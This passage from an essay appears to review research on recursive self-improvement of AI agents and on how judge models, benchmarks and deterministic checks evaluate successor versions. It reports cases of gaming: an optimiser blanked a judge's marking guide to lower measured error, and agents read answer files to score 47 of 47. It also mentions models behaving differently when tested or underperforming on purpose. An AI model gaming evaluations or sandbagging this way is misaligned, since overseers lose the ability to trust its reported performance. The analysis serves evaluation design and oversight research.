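Two earlier systems relied on benchmark scores that only weakly predicted later improvement. On two sets of coding tasks, the correlation between those scores and the best score among a version's descendants ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. The family pass rate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, after the researchers removed the branch containing the best descendant. These figures give more weight to versions with more test results. Without the weighting, the family pass rate was only a slightly better predictor on one set of tasks (0.51, against 0.41 and 0.44) but a much better one on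 the other.

With this method, the final agent solved 34 of 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 24 for the agent they both started from. The difference between the two systems could easily be luck, but the improvement over the starting agent is more convincing. In a longer run from a better starting agent, the pass rate also rose on 207 tasks that the search had never used, from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent.

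A new version has no descendants yet, so it can't be judged by their results. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the effect of an edit before running it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) used a simple formula for this, but its rankings had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured results. The agents selected by the formula were at best slightly better than those chosen by the Huxley-Gödel method.

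Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, had more success by asking a language model to predict which tasks an edited agent would pass. If the model predicted poor results, the agent could revise the edit once before testing it. On 166 coding tasks not used in the search, this produced a median gain of 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 without predictions. Every edit still went through a real test, so a wrong prediction could waste an attempt but not make a bad version look good.

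### When the judge has the last word

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes problems that can arise when a judge model makes the final decision. Wahi ran systems that repeatedly rewrote AI agents' instructions to raise their scores, mostly on legal documents, and recorded eleven ways the scores went wrong.

In one case, the system was revising an AI judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings. It replaced the judge's entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder.

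In another case, agents found files containing the answers and scored 47 out of 47. Without the files, they scored 68 per cent. Wahi noticed because one of the 47 cases contained a mistake that made it impossible to pass honestly. He now includes such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score suggests cheating.

Wahi's remedy is to treat the judge model's verdict as advice and base the final decision on *deterministic checks*, which are fixed rules in ordinary code. For example, a check can reject an edit that tells an agent to read files, even if the judge approved it. The system also reruns the tests after each edit and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls. In about fifty rounds, six edits that the judge had approved made performance worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

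This evidence comes from one person's work, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, a single model family and one run per result. It can't show how common these failures are, or how much better the remedy is than the alternatives. But one example is enough to show that a failure is possible, and these failures are more worrying in a system that keeps searching for higher scores. A judge that wrongly passes one answer in a hundred does little harm on ordinary work, but a search can find that answer and build on it.

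A judge can also improve along with the agents it judges, provided that something else decides when to replace it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) replaced the current judge only when a new one did better on a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. When a judge of this kind supplemented ordinary tests, the best coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of new tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a system without one. They also used the method to train agents to write scientific papers, and the share of papers accepted by a panel of AI judges rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent. The second result is weaker evidence, because the agents may have learned what AI judges tend to accept.

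### How far does the comparison with human institutions hold?

**Track records.** A model's score on tasks that it and its developers haven't used before is the equivalent of a forecaster's record. Developers have a large advantage over people who hire experts. Telling two similar forecasters apart can take more than a thousand questions each, which is years of work for a person, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once and finish in hours. The copies are also identical, whereas a surgeon may be tired or out of practice by the next operation.

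When tests are easy to run, developers are more likely to test many versions and keep the one with the highest score, which may be due to luck. If 100 versions each have a true pass rate of 50 per cent and take a test of 60 tasks, the highest score will typically be about 66 per cent. The chosen version therefore needs a second test on new tasks, as does the best of many forecasters.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters a great deal for tests of honesty and obedience, because a model could behave well only when it is likely to be checked. Tests of ability are less affected, since detecting a test isn't enough to solve a hard problem, although a model could do badly on purpose. A job applicant can also behave well only while being assessed, but an employer usually watches a new employee for months before trusting them with anything important.

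**Independent experts.** A developer might replace a panel of independent experts with judges from several model families. The benefit is limited because different companies train their models on much of the same text, and the models share many mistakes. In the study of *Nature* papers, two AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3.1 per cent for two human reviewers. Running one judge a thousand times is even less useful. It can average out random variation, but otherwise the repeated verdicts add no independent evidence, as with the guru's thousand followers.

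**Prizes.** A test that runs a program and checks its output works like the Longitude Prize, because the judge doesn't need to understand how the winner succeeded. Software also avoids the dispute over whether other watchmakers could copy Harrison's watch, since anyone with the files can copy a program exactly. But someone still has to state in advance what counts as success, and agents can cheat in a way Harrison could not. Wahi's agents did something much like finding the judge's answer key. Proof checkers resist this kind of cheating much better, but few of the qualities people want in a successor can be stated as a theorem.

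### Two views of self-improvement

A sceptic would expect self-improvement to slow down where trusted answers are no longer available. The best evidence is that systems that do well with a clear score do much worse without one. Opus 5.0's multiplier roughly halved without a clear score, and Wahi's judge approved changes that only a real test showed to be harmful. As systems improve, developers will need harder tasks with trusted answers, which fewer people will be able to supply. A system could then keep raising its score for a long time without getting better at what its developers care about.

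An optimist would reply that a system doesn't have to recognise a better successor in advance. It can create many, test them and keep the ones that work, which is how the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved on tasks it had never seen. Predictions only need to be good enough to make some of the tests unnecessary, and they already are. The strongest evidence for this view is the rapid rise in TasteVal's compute multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, the estimated probability that better research taste alone would make AI research keep speeding up rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

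They call that calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that models will get better at choosing problems as quickly as they have got better at choosing experiments. In *IdeaTaste*, newer models matched fewer human ideas than older ones, which counts against this assumption. The optimist's case is therefore strongest for work such as programming, where tests are easy to run and hard to cheat, and weakest for deciding what a successor should be good at.
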